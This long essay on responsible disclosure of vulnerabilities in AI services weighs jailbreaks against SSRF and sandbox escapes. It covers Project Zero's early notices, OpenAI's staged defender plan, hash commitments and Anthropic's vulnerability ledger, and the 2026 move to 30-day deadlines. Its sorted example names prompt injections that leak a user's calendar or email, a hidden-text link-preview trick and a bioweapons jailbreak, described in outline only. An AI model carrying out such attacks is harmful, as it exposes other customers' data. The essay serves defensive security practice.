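Finders have good reason to treat SSRF and RCE as more dangerous than a typical jailbreak, because both can reach far beyond the finder's account. Sysdig notes that machines running AI models often have broad cloud permissions, so one set of stolen credentials can compromise a whole cloud account. The reach varies, but a finder who follows the testing rules usually can't measure it, so it is safer to assume the worst and withhold the flaw.

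Another common argument for withholding these flaws is that attackers can easily reuse them. This seems right for the LMDeploy flaw, which took ten requests to exploit. It was less true of the PHP flaws. A researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) said that a memory protection made them hard to exploit remotely, and that most public exploits did not work reliably on real systems. A jailbreak may be a paragraph that anyone can copy, so if ease of reuse were the deciding factor, finders would withhold jailbreaks first.

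A better reason for treating SSRF and RCE vulnerabilities differently from jailbreaks is that they usually have a fix. Keeping them secret until they are fixed can prevent harm, whereas keeping a jailbreak secret may only postpone it.

The danger to other customers, who did not choose to take part in the research, is also a strong reason for secrecy. This reason applies equally to a prompt injection that forwards a stranger's email, so finders should sort their findings by effect and by the prospect of a fix, using the vulnerability class only as a first guess. A prompt injection that exposes other people's email should be withheld if the vendor is about to block it. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons can justify secrecy even without a complete fix, because anyone could be a victim.

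The published findings need checking too, because a mild one may help readers find a severe one. Suppose a finder reveals that an assistant's link preview can be tricked into displaying hidden text, and adds that a separate SSRF flaw remains private. If both flaws are in the link preview, readers can work out where to look for the second. The finder should either withhold both flaws or leave the class of the private one out of the post.

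### Objections to a warning without details

Critics argue that vague warnings frighten people who can do nothing in response. The PHP leak is a partial test of this claim, because many organisations reacted before full details were available. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution. About three weeks after the patch, there had been millions of attack attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought people had exaggerated the threat.

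Patching and shutdowns may have prevented other break-ins, so the small number does not prove that the precautions were unnecessary. Later reports were worse. Check Point, a maker of security equipment, described attacks on its products from 30 October onwards that installed backdoors and destructive tools.

PHP's users knew the date of the patch and could plan around it. A customer who reads that a chatbot has "a severe unfixed flaw" has much less information to act on. The warning is more useful if it suggests a proportionate precaution, such as not uploading medical records for now. If the finder can't suggest one, customers lose little by hearing about the flaw after it is fixed.

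Another objection is that the finder benefits most, by getting publicity for work that nobody can examine. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* makes a similar complaint about companies that learned of the PHP flaws in advance and raced to publish the news first. Akamai, which also sells protection against web attacks, still approved of a company that confirmed the leak but kept the technical details private. It objected to an independent researcher publishing a proof of concept before the patch.

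That distinction is sensible, because the confirmation came when rumours were already spreading and organisations needed to know whether to prepare. Someone who announces a secret flaw when there are no rumours doesn't have that justification. The claim may be true even if it is self-promotional, but readers can reasonably ask what the announcement helps anyone else to do.

Readers also cannot check the claim, as with requilence's mistaken warning about ChatGPT. In the PHP case, the forum post had the right identifiers and class of flaw but gave a severity score of 10.0, while PHP's maintainers rated both flaws 9.2. A hash commitment can later prove that the finder had written a particular report by a certain date, but not that the report is correct, so confirmation from the vendor or a coordinator is more useful to readers.

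### Project Zero's early notices

Under a trial that began on 29 July 2025, Google's Project Zero publishes a few facts about every flaw within about a week of reporting it, well before a fix. It names the vendor and product, and gives the report date and the date its 90-day deadline expires. It withholds the type of flaw, the cause and any proof of concept.

Tim Willis of Project Zero said early notices were meant to help companies that build products from other firms' components. A chip maker may fix its driver months before phone makers include the fix in their phones. With an early notice, the phone makers know to expect the fix. Willis conceded that the policy could bring unwelcome attention to vendors that are the only ones able to fix a flaw, but he thought a simple, consistent rule was worth it. Most hosted AI services are in the same position as those vendors, so Project Zero's main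 argument for early notices barely applies to their customers. It applies better when the flaw is in an open-source component that many AI services share.

The published list suggests that the notices may help attackers a little, although Willis rejected that idea, calling them "an alert, not a blueprint". On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero (2026) listed 44 unfixed flaws that were still within the deadline, and 25 of them were in Apple's "Image Codecs", the software that decodes pictures. This label describes something closer to a component than a product, and the number of entries suggests that the code is a good place to look for more flaws. Apple's image software was already an obvious target, so the list may have added little to what attackers knew.

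In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. Willis hoped that people no longer found the mere existence of a vulnerability alarming. Both could be right about different readers, since engineers see vulnerability lists every week and most chatbot users never do. Adding a severity rating would answer part of Schneier's objection without revealing where the flaw is.

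Schneier also pointed out that Google benefits when its team reduces confidence in competitors' products. Project Zero applies the policy to Google too, which offers some reassurance. Of the six flaws on the list that had passed the deadline without a fix on 3 November, five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The concern still applies to AI services, where a company may find a flaw in a rival's chatbot and gain customers by announcing it. Such a company should follow a fixed rule written before it found the flaw.

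### OpenAI's plan for telling defenders first

A finder can also give full details to a few people who can protect others, while the public hears nothing. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes this approach in the PHP case, where OpenAI and partners such as Cloudflare prepared protections before the announcement. OpenAI then proposed a general plan with five stages for critical flaws in widely used software:

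1. The software's maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Affected organisations get a head start, so that a hosting company, for instance, can test a temporary defence.
3. Government agencies join the response.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
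5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help people to install it.

Under the plan, early access depends on a recipient's protective role, the time it needs to prepare and its ability to handle sensitive information. Each recipient gets only what its work requires, which might be signs of an attack to look for in its logs or a working exploit. The maintainers have the final say, and everyone reconsiders the schedule if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it or the repair stalls. OpenAI justifies these limits by warning that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

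The weakness of the plan is that any recipient may leak. If 50 organisations know about a flaw and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the formula from the discovery model gives a 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, chance of at least one leak. These numbers are also illustrative, and the formula assumes that recipients act independently, but real recipients talk to each other.

The PHP embargo failed in more than one way. The consultant who wrote the forum post later apologised and said they had not known about any embargo. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, they say their contact had told them there was none, after hearing the same from someone else. Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the patch in advance, also published fixed versions more than six hours early. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study those versions while most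 users still had no fix. Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision by saying he had consulted other researchers and released the fix to everyone, not just to paying customers.

A flaw in a single hosted AI service usually requires only the first stage, because telling 50 other companies would add risk without protecting anyone. The wider plan makes sense when the flaw is in a shared component such as LMDeploy. A finder who doesn't know whether the flaw is in a shared component can ask the vendor, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC, before telling anyone else.

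### Sorting a set of findings

Suppose a finder has reported four flaws in an AI assistant. The first is a jailbreak that produces rude jokes, and the second is a prompt injection that can send a user's calendar to a stranger. The third is an SSRF flaw in the document importer, and the fourth lets code escape from the sandbox. The vendor has confirmed all four and expects to fix all but the jailbreak within a month.

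The finder can publish the jailbreak if the programme's terms allow it, since a delay protects nobody. They should wait to publish the calendar attack, as with the SSRF flaw and the escape, because it harms other users and a fix is coming. In the jailbreak post, they should not mention the document importer, even as a convenient way to deliver the prompt.

Since the vendor is responding, the finder has little reason to mention the other three flaws. Mentioning them without written permission would also breach Anthropic's rules. If the vendor had left the reports unanswered for weeks, and no agreement forbade it, a short public statement might be worth the risk. It could read: "On 3 March we reported flaws in this assistant that could expose other customers' data. They are not yet fixed. Until they are, we suggest disconnecting your calendar and not uploading confidential documents."

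This wording includes the product, the date, the effect and something users can do. It leaves out "SSRF", "sandbox" and the number of flaws. The advice about calendars and documents gives attackers a rough idea of where to look, so the finder should include it only if enough customers are likely to follow it.

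## Proving that a withheld finding exists

When a finder publishes three mild flaws in a chatbot and mentions a fourth, critical one that has to stay private, readers must take the fourth on trust, because someone who had found no such flaw could make the same claim. Large companies have this problem too. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of severe flaws in other people's software, and over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) conceded in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that leaving out the details made some of their claims difficult to verify.

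The vendor can confirm the flaw, a bounty platform can show that it paid for the report, or a trusted outsider can examine the evidence. The finder can also publish a hash commitment, a short fingerprint of the secret report that anyone can check against the report once it is public. This requires no one else's cooperation, but it is the weakest evidence of the four.

### Confirmation by the vendor

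The vendor has the code and the logs, so its confirmation settles most doubts about whether a flaw is real. When Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered some of its business systems, readers no longer had to rely on Cathedral's word. A vendor could confirm a withheld finding in one sentence that acknowledges a critical report and says a fix is in progress, which would tell attackers very little.

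Vendors may say nothing, or may confirm something narrower than the finder claims, as OpenAI did with Uzonyi. Silence is weak evidence against a finding. Anthropic (2026) says it had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers by 2 November and had received responses on 3,635 of them (71%). Many of the other reports may still be waiting in a queue.

### A platform's record

Bounty platforms publish feeds of recent activity. HackerOne's feed covers only public programmes and lists undisclosed reports, with their titles redacted, once the programme has closed them or paid a reward. Bugcrowd's *Viewing Activity Feed in CrowdStream* describes a similar feed that can show the researcher's name, the flaw's priority and the reward. That feed omits the programme's name for undisclosed submissions, so a reader may see that a researcher earned a large reward without learning which company paid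 it.

Even a bare list of payments can suggest that a severe finding exists. The day after OpenAI announced its bounty, Fortune (2023) found 14 accepted vulnerabilities listed on Bugcrowd. Most had earned $200 to $300, but one had earned $6,500, so anyone could infer that it was much more severe than the rest.

A bounty payment is hard to fake because the vendor has spent money on the finding. But it comes only after the vendor has accepted the report, so it can't help a finder whose report nobody has read. Once a HackerOne report is closed, the finder can also request limited disclosure, which shows the summary and timeline but hides all comments and attachments.

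### A trusted third party

A coordinator such as CERT/CC, or a respected security firm, can examine the evidence for a withheld finding and vouch for it. Anthropic has engaged six outside firms to reproduce its models' findings. By 2 November 2026 they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. These confirmations are much better evidence than the 37,966 "candidates" Anthropic also counts, since those are the models' suspicions before anyone has checked them.

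The firms work for Anthropic, however, and it bypassed them for most of its reports, sending 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers. It warns that these may include false positives. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) points out that the 94.2% also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers may choose not to fix.

An independent finder who consults a third party adds one more person who could leak the details, and a bounty's secrecy terms may forbid it.

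Cryptographers have tried to replace the third party with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. DARPA (2021), the US military's research agency, reported that two teams it funded had proved that software was exploitable while keeping the critical details secret. One team, led by the company Galois, did this for a memory flaw that was already known. Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth* presents a tool for such proofs, for finders who fear that a vendor will ignore a private report and that a public one would help attackers.

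A proof of this kind would show that the flaw can be exploited, which a hash commitment cannot do. But the proof is about a particular program, so the finder needs a copy of its code. Finders can get the code for an open-source component of an AI service, but someone testing ChatGPT from outside has no copy of its server software.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the text. A finder can use a hash function, H, as follows:

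1. The finder writes the full report, m, and saves the exact file.
2. The finder's computer picks a long random value, s.
3. The finder computes c = H(s, m), the hash of the two joined together.
4. The finder publishes c and keeps s and m secret.
5. After the fix, the finder releases s and m. Anyone can recompute H(s, m) and compare the result with c.

Stanford University's *Commitments and the Random Oracle Model*, a set of lecture notes, defines the two properties that make this useful. A commitment is hiding if c does not reveal the message, meaning that commitments to any two messages, made with random values of s, look alike to an observer. A commitment is binding if nobody can feasibly find two different messages, each with its own s, that give the same c. Hiding protects users while the flaw is open, and binding later protects readers by preventing the finder from writing a report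 to match whatever the vendor fixed.

Longer hashes make binding harder to break. A dishonest finder would prepare many versions of two different reports in advance and look for a version of each that share the same hash. With an n-bit hash, this takes about 2^(n/2) attempts. Carlini and colleagues used 224-bit hashes, so cheating would have taken them about 2^112 (5 × 10^33) attempts.

The random value s keeps the finding hidden. Suppose a finder leaves it out and publishes the hash of one line, such as "SSRF in the document importer". An attacker can list plausible lines by combining products, features and types of flaw, and then hash each one. At a billion hashes a second, checking a billion lines takes about a second, and a match reveals the finding. The Stanford notes reject H(m) as a commitment for this reason.

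If s is a random 128-bit value, the attacker has to try 2^128 values, about 3.4 × 10^38, for every line on the list. At a billion values per second, a single line would take around 10^22 years.

Publishing s beside the hash makes the report as easy to guess as it would be without s, and losing s or altering the file makes the commitment impossible to check. The finder should give s a fixed length so that nobody can dispute where s ends and m begins. The finder should also post the hash somewhere that outsiders date, such as a public mailing list, because a finder can backdate a post on their own site. Each flaw needs its own commitment, because opening a shared one when the first flaw is fixed would reveal the others too.

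A finder can combine a commitment with the vendor's confirmation by sending s with the private report. The vendor can then say publicly that the hash matches a report it received, without discussing the contents. Under secrecy terms as strict as Anthropic's, a finder should publish the hash with no caption, because a caption such as "hash of my critical Claude report" reveals that a flaw exists.

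### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

The largest public example of hash commitments is Anthropic's. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of documents about browser exploits, a flaw in software that runs virtual machines, and other unpatched findings. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. On 22 May, Anthropic opened a dashboard with a ledger of commitments. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a public mailing list, recorded the opening figure of 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects. By 2 November the figure had grown to 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, and the ledger held 7,349 SHA-3-512 hashes.

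The ledger covers flaws that Claude found in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to open-source software and to closed-source software that the company has permission to test. Outsiders' reports about Claude itself fall under other rules, which require even a flaw's existence to be kept secret. The two cases differ somewhat, because a hash in a list covering hundreds of projects doesn't indicate which product is affected, while a finder who mentions Claude does. Still, Anthropic evidently thinks it is safe to publish the existence and severity of thousands of unfixed flaws.

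Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) sets out what becomes public at each stage:

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | Hash and commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, project and type of flaw, with a link to the details |

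The ledger marks an entry as "disclosed" at the second stage, when only the maintainer has the details. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, its hash and date stay in the list with the word "withdrawn", and they are crossed out if the finding was still secret. A withdrawal may mean that the finding was wrong or already known, or only that someone edited the report, which changed its hash.

Anthropic hashes a structured document containing the identifier, project, title, type of flaw, location in the code, times of creation and discovery, severity ratings, description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw. The document includes only a hash of the proof of concept, so Anthropic can release the document for checking and still keep the working exploit private. Because the severity ratings are in the document, nobody can secretly change them later. When an outside firm revises its rating,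 the public page shows both the old value and the new one.

The hashed fields include no random value, so the ledger's secrecy depends on how hard the document is to guess. A complete report is very hard to guess because an attacker would have to reproduce every word of the description and the hash of the exploit file. Entries with little text are easier to guess, and Anthropic records any unknown or omitted field as null. The identifier adds some protection, but it ends in only eight letters and digits, which allow at most 36^8, or 2.8 trillion, combinations. An attacker who had guessed everything else could try them all in 47 minutes at a billion a second. Having to guess the exact times as well would slow the search. Adding a random 128-bit field would remove the doubt with almost no extra effort.

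### What a commitment leaves unproved

A commitment shows that somebody had a certain file by a certain date. Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that the committed files "could be empty".

A file can describe a flaw that does not exist. Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, recounts the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl. Of the five findings Mythos reported in curl, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Counting hashes can also overstate the number of flaws. According to EconoTimes, the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates on 2 November, more than a fifth of its entries.

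A commitment also does not establish severity, because a sealed rating of "critical" is only the opinion of the person who sealed it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among findings assessed by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's outside firms agreed with Claude far more often, giving exactly the same rating in 88% of 1,868 cases. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply rules specific to their project.

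The hash also does not show whether anyone has reported the flaw. Garrity counted 191 ledger entries that Anthropic apparently had not yet sent to a maintainer. The flaw may also no longer exist. For 18 of the findings Anthropic had revealed by then, a patch had come out before Anthropic reported the flaw.

The "date committed" in Anthropic's ledger comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or published the hash. If an entry dated August first appeared in November, it proves only that the document existed by November.

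### Committing to many guesses

A boaster can abuse commitments by making many of them. Suppose someone writes 100 short reports, each guessing at a flaw in a different feature of some AI service, and publishes the 100 hashes in scattered places. If each guess has a 2% chance of matching something the vendor later fixes, and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The boaster then reveals a matching report and never mentions the other 99, which deceives readers even though the commitment is mathematically sound.

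A complete public ledger makes this much harder, because readers can see how many commitments stay unopened, and one success in a list of 100 looks like guessing. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash and publishes a checksum of each dated snapshot, so someone who had saved an older copy could show that an entry had disappeared. Withdrawals are still a gap, because readers never see the contents of an entry withdrawn before its release. They can count the withdrawn entries, though, and there were 419 on 2 November.

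No ledger can rule out that a finder keeps a second, hidden list under another name. A finder can reduce suspicion by stating at the start how many commitments they have made, and by committing to full reports. Full reports help because it is fairly easy to guess that a document importer has an SSRF flaw, but guessing the exact steps that trigger it is close to finding the flaw.

### VulnCheck's criticism of the ledger

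A commitment does not force its publisher to open it. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in June 2026, ten entries were still secret after passing Anthropic's 90-day deadline, and another 168 were due within 30 days. The ledger had not changed in the nearly three weeks since its launch. It showed 27 fixed findings, although Anthropic's announcement had mentioned 88 published advisories. It also left out a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had named in its first report on the project.

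Anthropic has since added the FreeBSD flaw and many others. But by September, Garrity had seen only two bulk updates, and the reveal dates in the ledger did not match the dates the findings had actually appeared. The dashboard also showed 421 patched findings, but the ledger showed 202 as fixed. In November the figures were 629 and 217. That month Anthropic also lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports sent to maintainers, after discovering that many of its findings were duplicates.

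Garrity went further and questioned Anthropic's rate of valid findings, then 91.4%, because the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This argument is weaker because the rate counts duplicates as valid, editing a report can produce a withdrawal, and a real flaw may go unpatched for months.

Garrity was right to be concerned about the overdue entries. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports had passed the deadline without publication. It gave the maintainers 30 more days, until at least mid-December, and said it would then publish the reports. Garrity could count the late entries five months earlier because Anthropic had published its commitments with their dates.

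## Setting the date of publication

A disclosure deadline is the date on which a finder will publish a flaw even if the vendor has not fixed it. For more than a decade, many finders gave vendors 90 days. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic announced that they would cut this to 30 days. Anthropic's change would apply to serious flaws from January 2027, and Project Zero's to all flaws from 2028. Both argued that AI has made it much more likely that someone else will find the same flaw while the vendor is still working on it.

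### How a deadline works

Disclosure periods start at different points. Project Zero counts from the day it notifies the vendor. CERT/CC typically counts from the day it first tries to reach the vendor, so a vendor cannot gain time by leaving an email unread. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page counts from when a fix is ready. A reporter or an affected company can then ask the kernel team to hold the fix back for up to 7 days, or 14 for an exceptionally critical bug, while others test it and prepare to install it.

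These starting points can conflict. On linux-distros, a private mailing list where makers of Linux distributions prepare for security announcements, the embargo runs from the first message, whether or not a fix exists. If a finder writes to the kernel team and the list on the same day, the list's embargo may run out before anyone has written a fix. The kernel team therefore asks finders not to contact the list until the maintainers have accepted a fix. When reporting to a company, a finder can avoid similar confusion by giving a calendar date for publication in the first message instead of a number of days.

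Once a vendor releases a patch, a shorter wait usually replaces the original deadline, so that users can install the patch before the details come out. Under the "90+30" rule, which Project Zero followed from 2021 until November 2026, vendors had 90 days to release a patch and users then had 30 days to install it. If a vendor patched a flaw on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77, and if the patch came on day 83, it published them on day 113. A vendor that needed slightly more than 90 days could ask for 14 more, and the details then came out on day 120. Without a patch, they came out on day 90, so a vendor close to the deadline could delay publication by up to 30 days by finishing on time.

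Delaying publication of the details helps users only until somebody works out the flaw from the patch. On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported a severe flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The React team disclosed the flaw and released a patch four days later, after the hosting company Vercel and other providers had put protections in place, according to CyberScoop. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025) recounts holding back a proof of concept until somebody else's began to circulate, about 30 hours after the announcement, and then publishing too.

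If attackers are already using a flaw, Google and Anthropic shorten the deadline to 7 days, because secrecy no longer keeps the flaw from people who would misuse it. Anthropic may add 7 days if the maintainer is working on a fix. A finder who reports a flaw in a hosted service has to ask the vendor whether attackers are using it.

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* gives other reasons for moving a publication date. A finder might publish early if the vendor denies that the flaw exists, or wait if the vendor is making honest progress or discovers late that other products depend on the faulty code. CERT/CC also warns that every agreed date is provisional, because someone outside the agreement may publish the flaw or use it to attack users first.

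### From 45 days to 90

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It still uses that deadline. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that if no responsible body publishes flaws, the people who find them often feel they must do so themselves to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC rejects a shorter deadline, saying that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that announcing flaws nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety.

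For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes in that time took more than six months and some never came. The team then adopted a 90-day deadline. When Google (2015) extended the deadline to the rest of the company, it described 90 days as a middle-of-the-road choice. The Zero Day Initiative, a well-known buyer of vulnerability reports, allowed 120 days.

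Vendors mostly met Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Between February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day grace period, and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, leaving 60 that Project Zero published without a patch. The team granted longer extensions in only 10 cases in its history. One was for the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which stayed private for 216 days.

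These figures do not show how much of the speed was due to the deadline, since there is no comparison group of similar reports without one. Project Zero's earlier experience with the same kinds of vendor suggests that it helped a lot. The team also found that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, though other things may have changed at that company too. Project Zero acknowledges that deadlines also had a drawback, because some vendors prioritized its reports over those without deadlines.

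Project Zero tried a fixed date in 2020. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes a trial in which the team waited the full 90 days even if the vendor had fixed the flaw early. The team switched to 90+30 the following year.

### The changes of 2026

In May 2026, the Linux kernel project adopted a rule that treats bugs found with AI as already public, because researchers running the same AI tools on the same code kept reporting the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, said these duplicates had made its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

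GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, considered this too extreme and unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressured to fix everything at once. It instead cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August. GNOME (2026) gives a reason that would apply even without AI. Its maintainers usually fix a flaw within three weeks or not at all, so the other two months of secrecy achieved nothing. Outside contributors sometimes fixed neglected flaws once they became public.

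Project Zero announced its new policy, "Full X", on 13 November. Under the policy, it publishes each vulnerability X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a fix. X is 90 now, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero has also dropped the grace period and the extra month for installing patches. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, the team no longer considers that month meaningful, because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

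Project Zero also wanted to stop negotiating with vendors. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it often had to argue over whether a flaw counted as fixed. Help Net Security lists the remaining exceptions: flaws under attack, flaws others have already published, and cases where the vendor asks for publication. Hardware flaws may still occasionally be published later.

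Anthropic followed on 16 November. From 1 January 2027, it will give vendors and maintainers 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can request 14 more days. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) adds that Anthropic will agree on separate timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. Reports already open on 1 January keep their old deadline, so a serious flaw reported on 31 December 2026 can stay private until 31 March, while one reported the next day is due for publication on 31 January.

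Anthropic's rule is less clear about when to publish after a patch. In one passage, the company aims to share details at the deadline or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier. In another, it generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. VulnCheck complained about the same conflict in the previous version. The two passages are compatible if Anthropic means to publish an outline with the patch and the full details 30 days later.

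OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for publication. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor is unresponsive or has not acted diligently, or if publication is needed to protect users or the public. These grounds are broad enough to let OpenAI publish when it thinks it should, but vendors can't predict from them when that will be.

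| Finder or project | Deadline | Effect of an early patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | None |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | Full details about 30 days after the patch |
| CERT/CC | 45 days, negotiable | Depends on the case |
| GNOME | 30 days | Publication when the fix is ready |
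| OpenAI | None | Publication usually still needs consent |

### Whom the deadlines bind

The Project Zero, Anthropic and OpenAI policies in this table apply to flaws they find in other people's products, not to outside reports of flaws in Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. For example, a researcher who finds server-side request forgery (SSRF) in Claude still needs Anthropic's consent to publish after 30 days, under its rule for incoming reports.

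Anthropic is therefore asking volunteer maintainers to fix serious flaws within a month without promising the same for its own services. This is partly excusable because Anthropic's outgoing reports concern code that anyone can search, while a closed service gives attackers less to work with. But Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if one model can find a flaw, another can too, and that also applies to Claude's own servers. A researcher negotiating a publication date with Anthropic can fairly quote this reasoning, though it isn't contractually binding.

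Google accepts the same 90-day disclosure deadline it sets for vendors. But Project Zero is only one team there, so researchers should not assume the whole company will move to 60 days in February.

A finder who has not agreed to a vendor's terms can adopt any of these deadlines. If the finder reports through CERT/CC, its 45-day rule also applies, provided that CERT/CC accepts the case and no secrecy clause prevents the finder from contacting it.

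### A flaw reported on 1 March 2027

The table applies each rule to a severe software flaw that a finder reports on 1 March 2027 and that nobody is exploiting. It shows when the full details would be published if the vendor never produces a patch, produces one after 20 days, or produces one after 50 days.

| Rule | No patch | Patch on 21 March | Patch on 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 days | 31 March | 20 April | 31 March |
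| CERT/CC, 45 days | 15 April | 15 April | 15 April |
| Project Zero, 60 days | 30 April | 30 April | 30 April |
| Project Zero's old 90+30 | 30 May | 20 April | 20 May |

Anthropic could move publication from 31 March to 14 April for a maintainer who was making progress, but that would still be six days before the patch in the last column. CERT/CC can negotiate a different date. If attackers were already using the flaw on 1 March, Anthropic and Google would both aim for 8 March.

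Project Zero's new policy sometimes leads to later publication than the old one. If a vendor patches the flaw on 21 March, the details would have been published on 20 April under 90+30, but the 60-day rule delays them until 30 April, which gives users ten more days to install the patch. Slow vendors lose the most under the new policy, because if the patch comes out on 29 April, their users have one day to install it before the details appear, instead of 30.

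A deadline set by counting days can also fall when few people are at work to respond. The old 90-day deadline, for example, would have fallen on the Sunday before a public holiday in both the US and the UK. A finder can avoid this by choosing the next working day when writing the first report.

### How often other people find the same flaw

An embargo is useful only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. In April 2026, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing for their orders. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Anand was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, roughly one every four days. At that pace, about seven more people would find the flaw during a 30-day embargo and about 21 during a 90-day one. Neither embargo would keep the flaw secret, so a shorter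 deadline would help only by getting the vendor to fix it sooner.

One shop's flaw is weak evidence about the average, especially as Anand considered it easy to exploit. More people will find such a flaw than one deep in a product. But the shop could count only the people who reported it, and anyone planning to steal goods would have kept quiet.

In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to the public mailing list oss-security, Lang (2026) describes the same pattern at Red Hat, a large Linux company, where independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while these were still under embargo. Lang gives no numbers. Google's duplicate reports have risen fifteenfold since 2023, but that is the number of duplicates, not their share of all reports. If the total number of reports grew nearly as much, the chance that any one flaw has a second finder may have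 risen far less.

In another case, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim and the makers of Linux distributions agreed to an embargo of only five days on a flaw called Dirty Frag. The embargo failed within hours, when someone else who had independently found the same class of flaw published it before any distribution had a patch ready.

Anand also tested how quickly an attacker could build an exploit from a patch. Using changes to React's code, and a language model for most of the work, Anand had a working exploit in 30 minutes. It could only make a test application stop responding, which is much less serious than taking over a server. Still, the result supports Project Zero's decision to drop the extra month, at least for software whose patches attackers can read.

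Much of this evidence comes from open-source projects, where anyone can give the code to a language model. The shop is the more relevant comparison for hosted AI services, because eleven people who didn't work there found its flaw.

### Objections from maintainers and vendors

The oss-security discussion was about whether to keep embargoes at all. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, saw a case for making many reports public as soon as they arrived. Stanley explains that the flood of private reports was causing accidents that broke embargoes early. Developers were also pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. Publishing reports immediately would let the wider community share the work.

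Stanley's colleagues disagreed. Some AI companies promise business customers not to learn from their prompts, and new data takes about six months to reach a public model, longer than the projects' 90-day limit. They also said AI services are slow and expensive, so saying anyone could find a flaw with one is like saying anyone could find it with enough time and money. That objection was reasonable in April, but it gets weaker as models become cheaper, and it does not explain the duplicates Red Hat was already seeing. Stanley settled for advising colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

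Other maintainers object to short deadlines because they do not have enough people. In *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, Pipping (2026) hoped that no other project would copy GNOME's 30-day deadline, since several reports can arrive at nearly the same time. Pipping added that a deadline that suits GNOME's maintainers may not suit those of other projects. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

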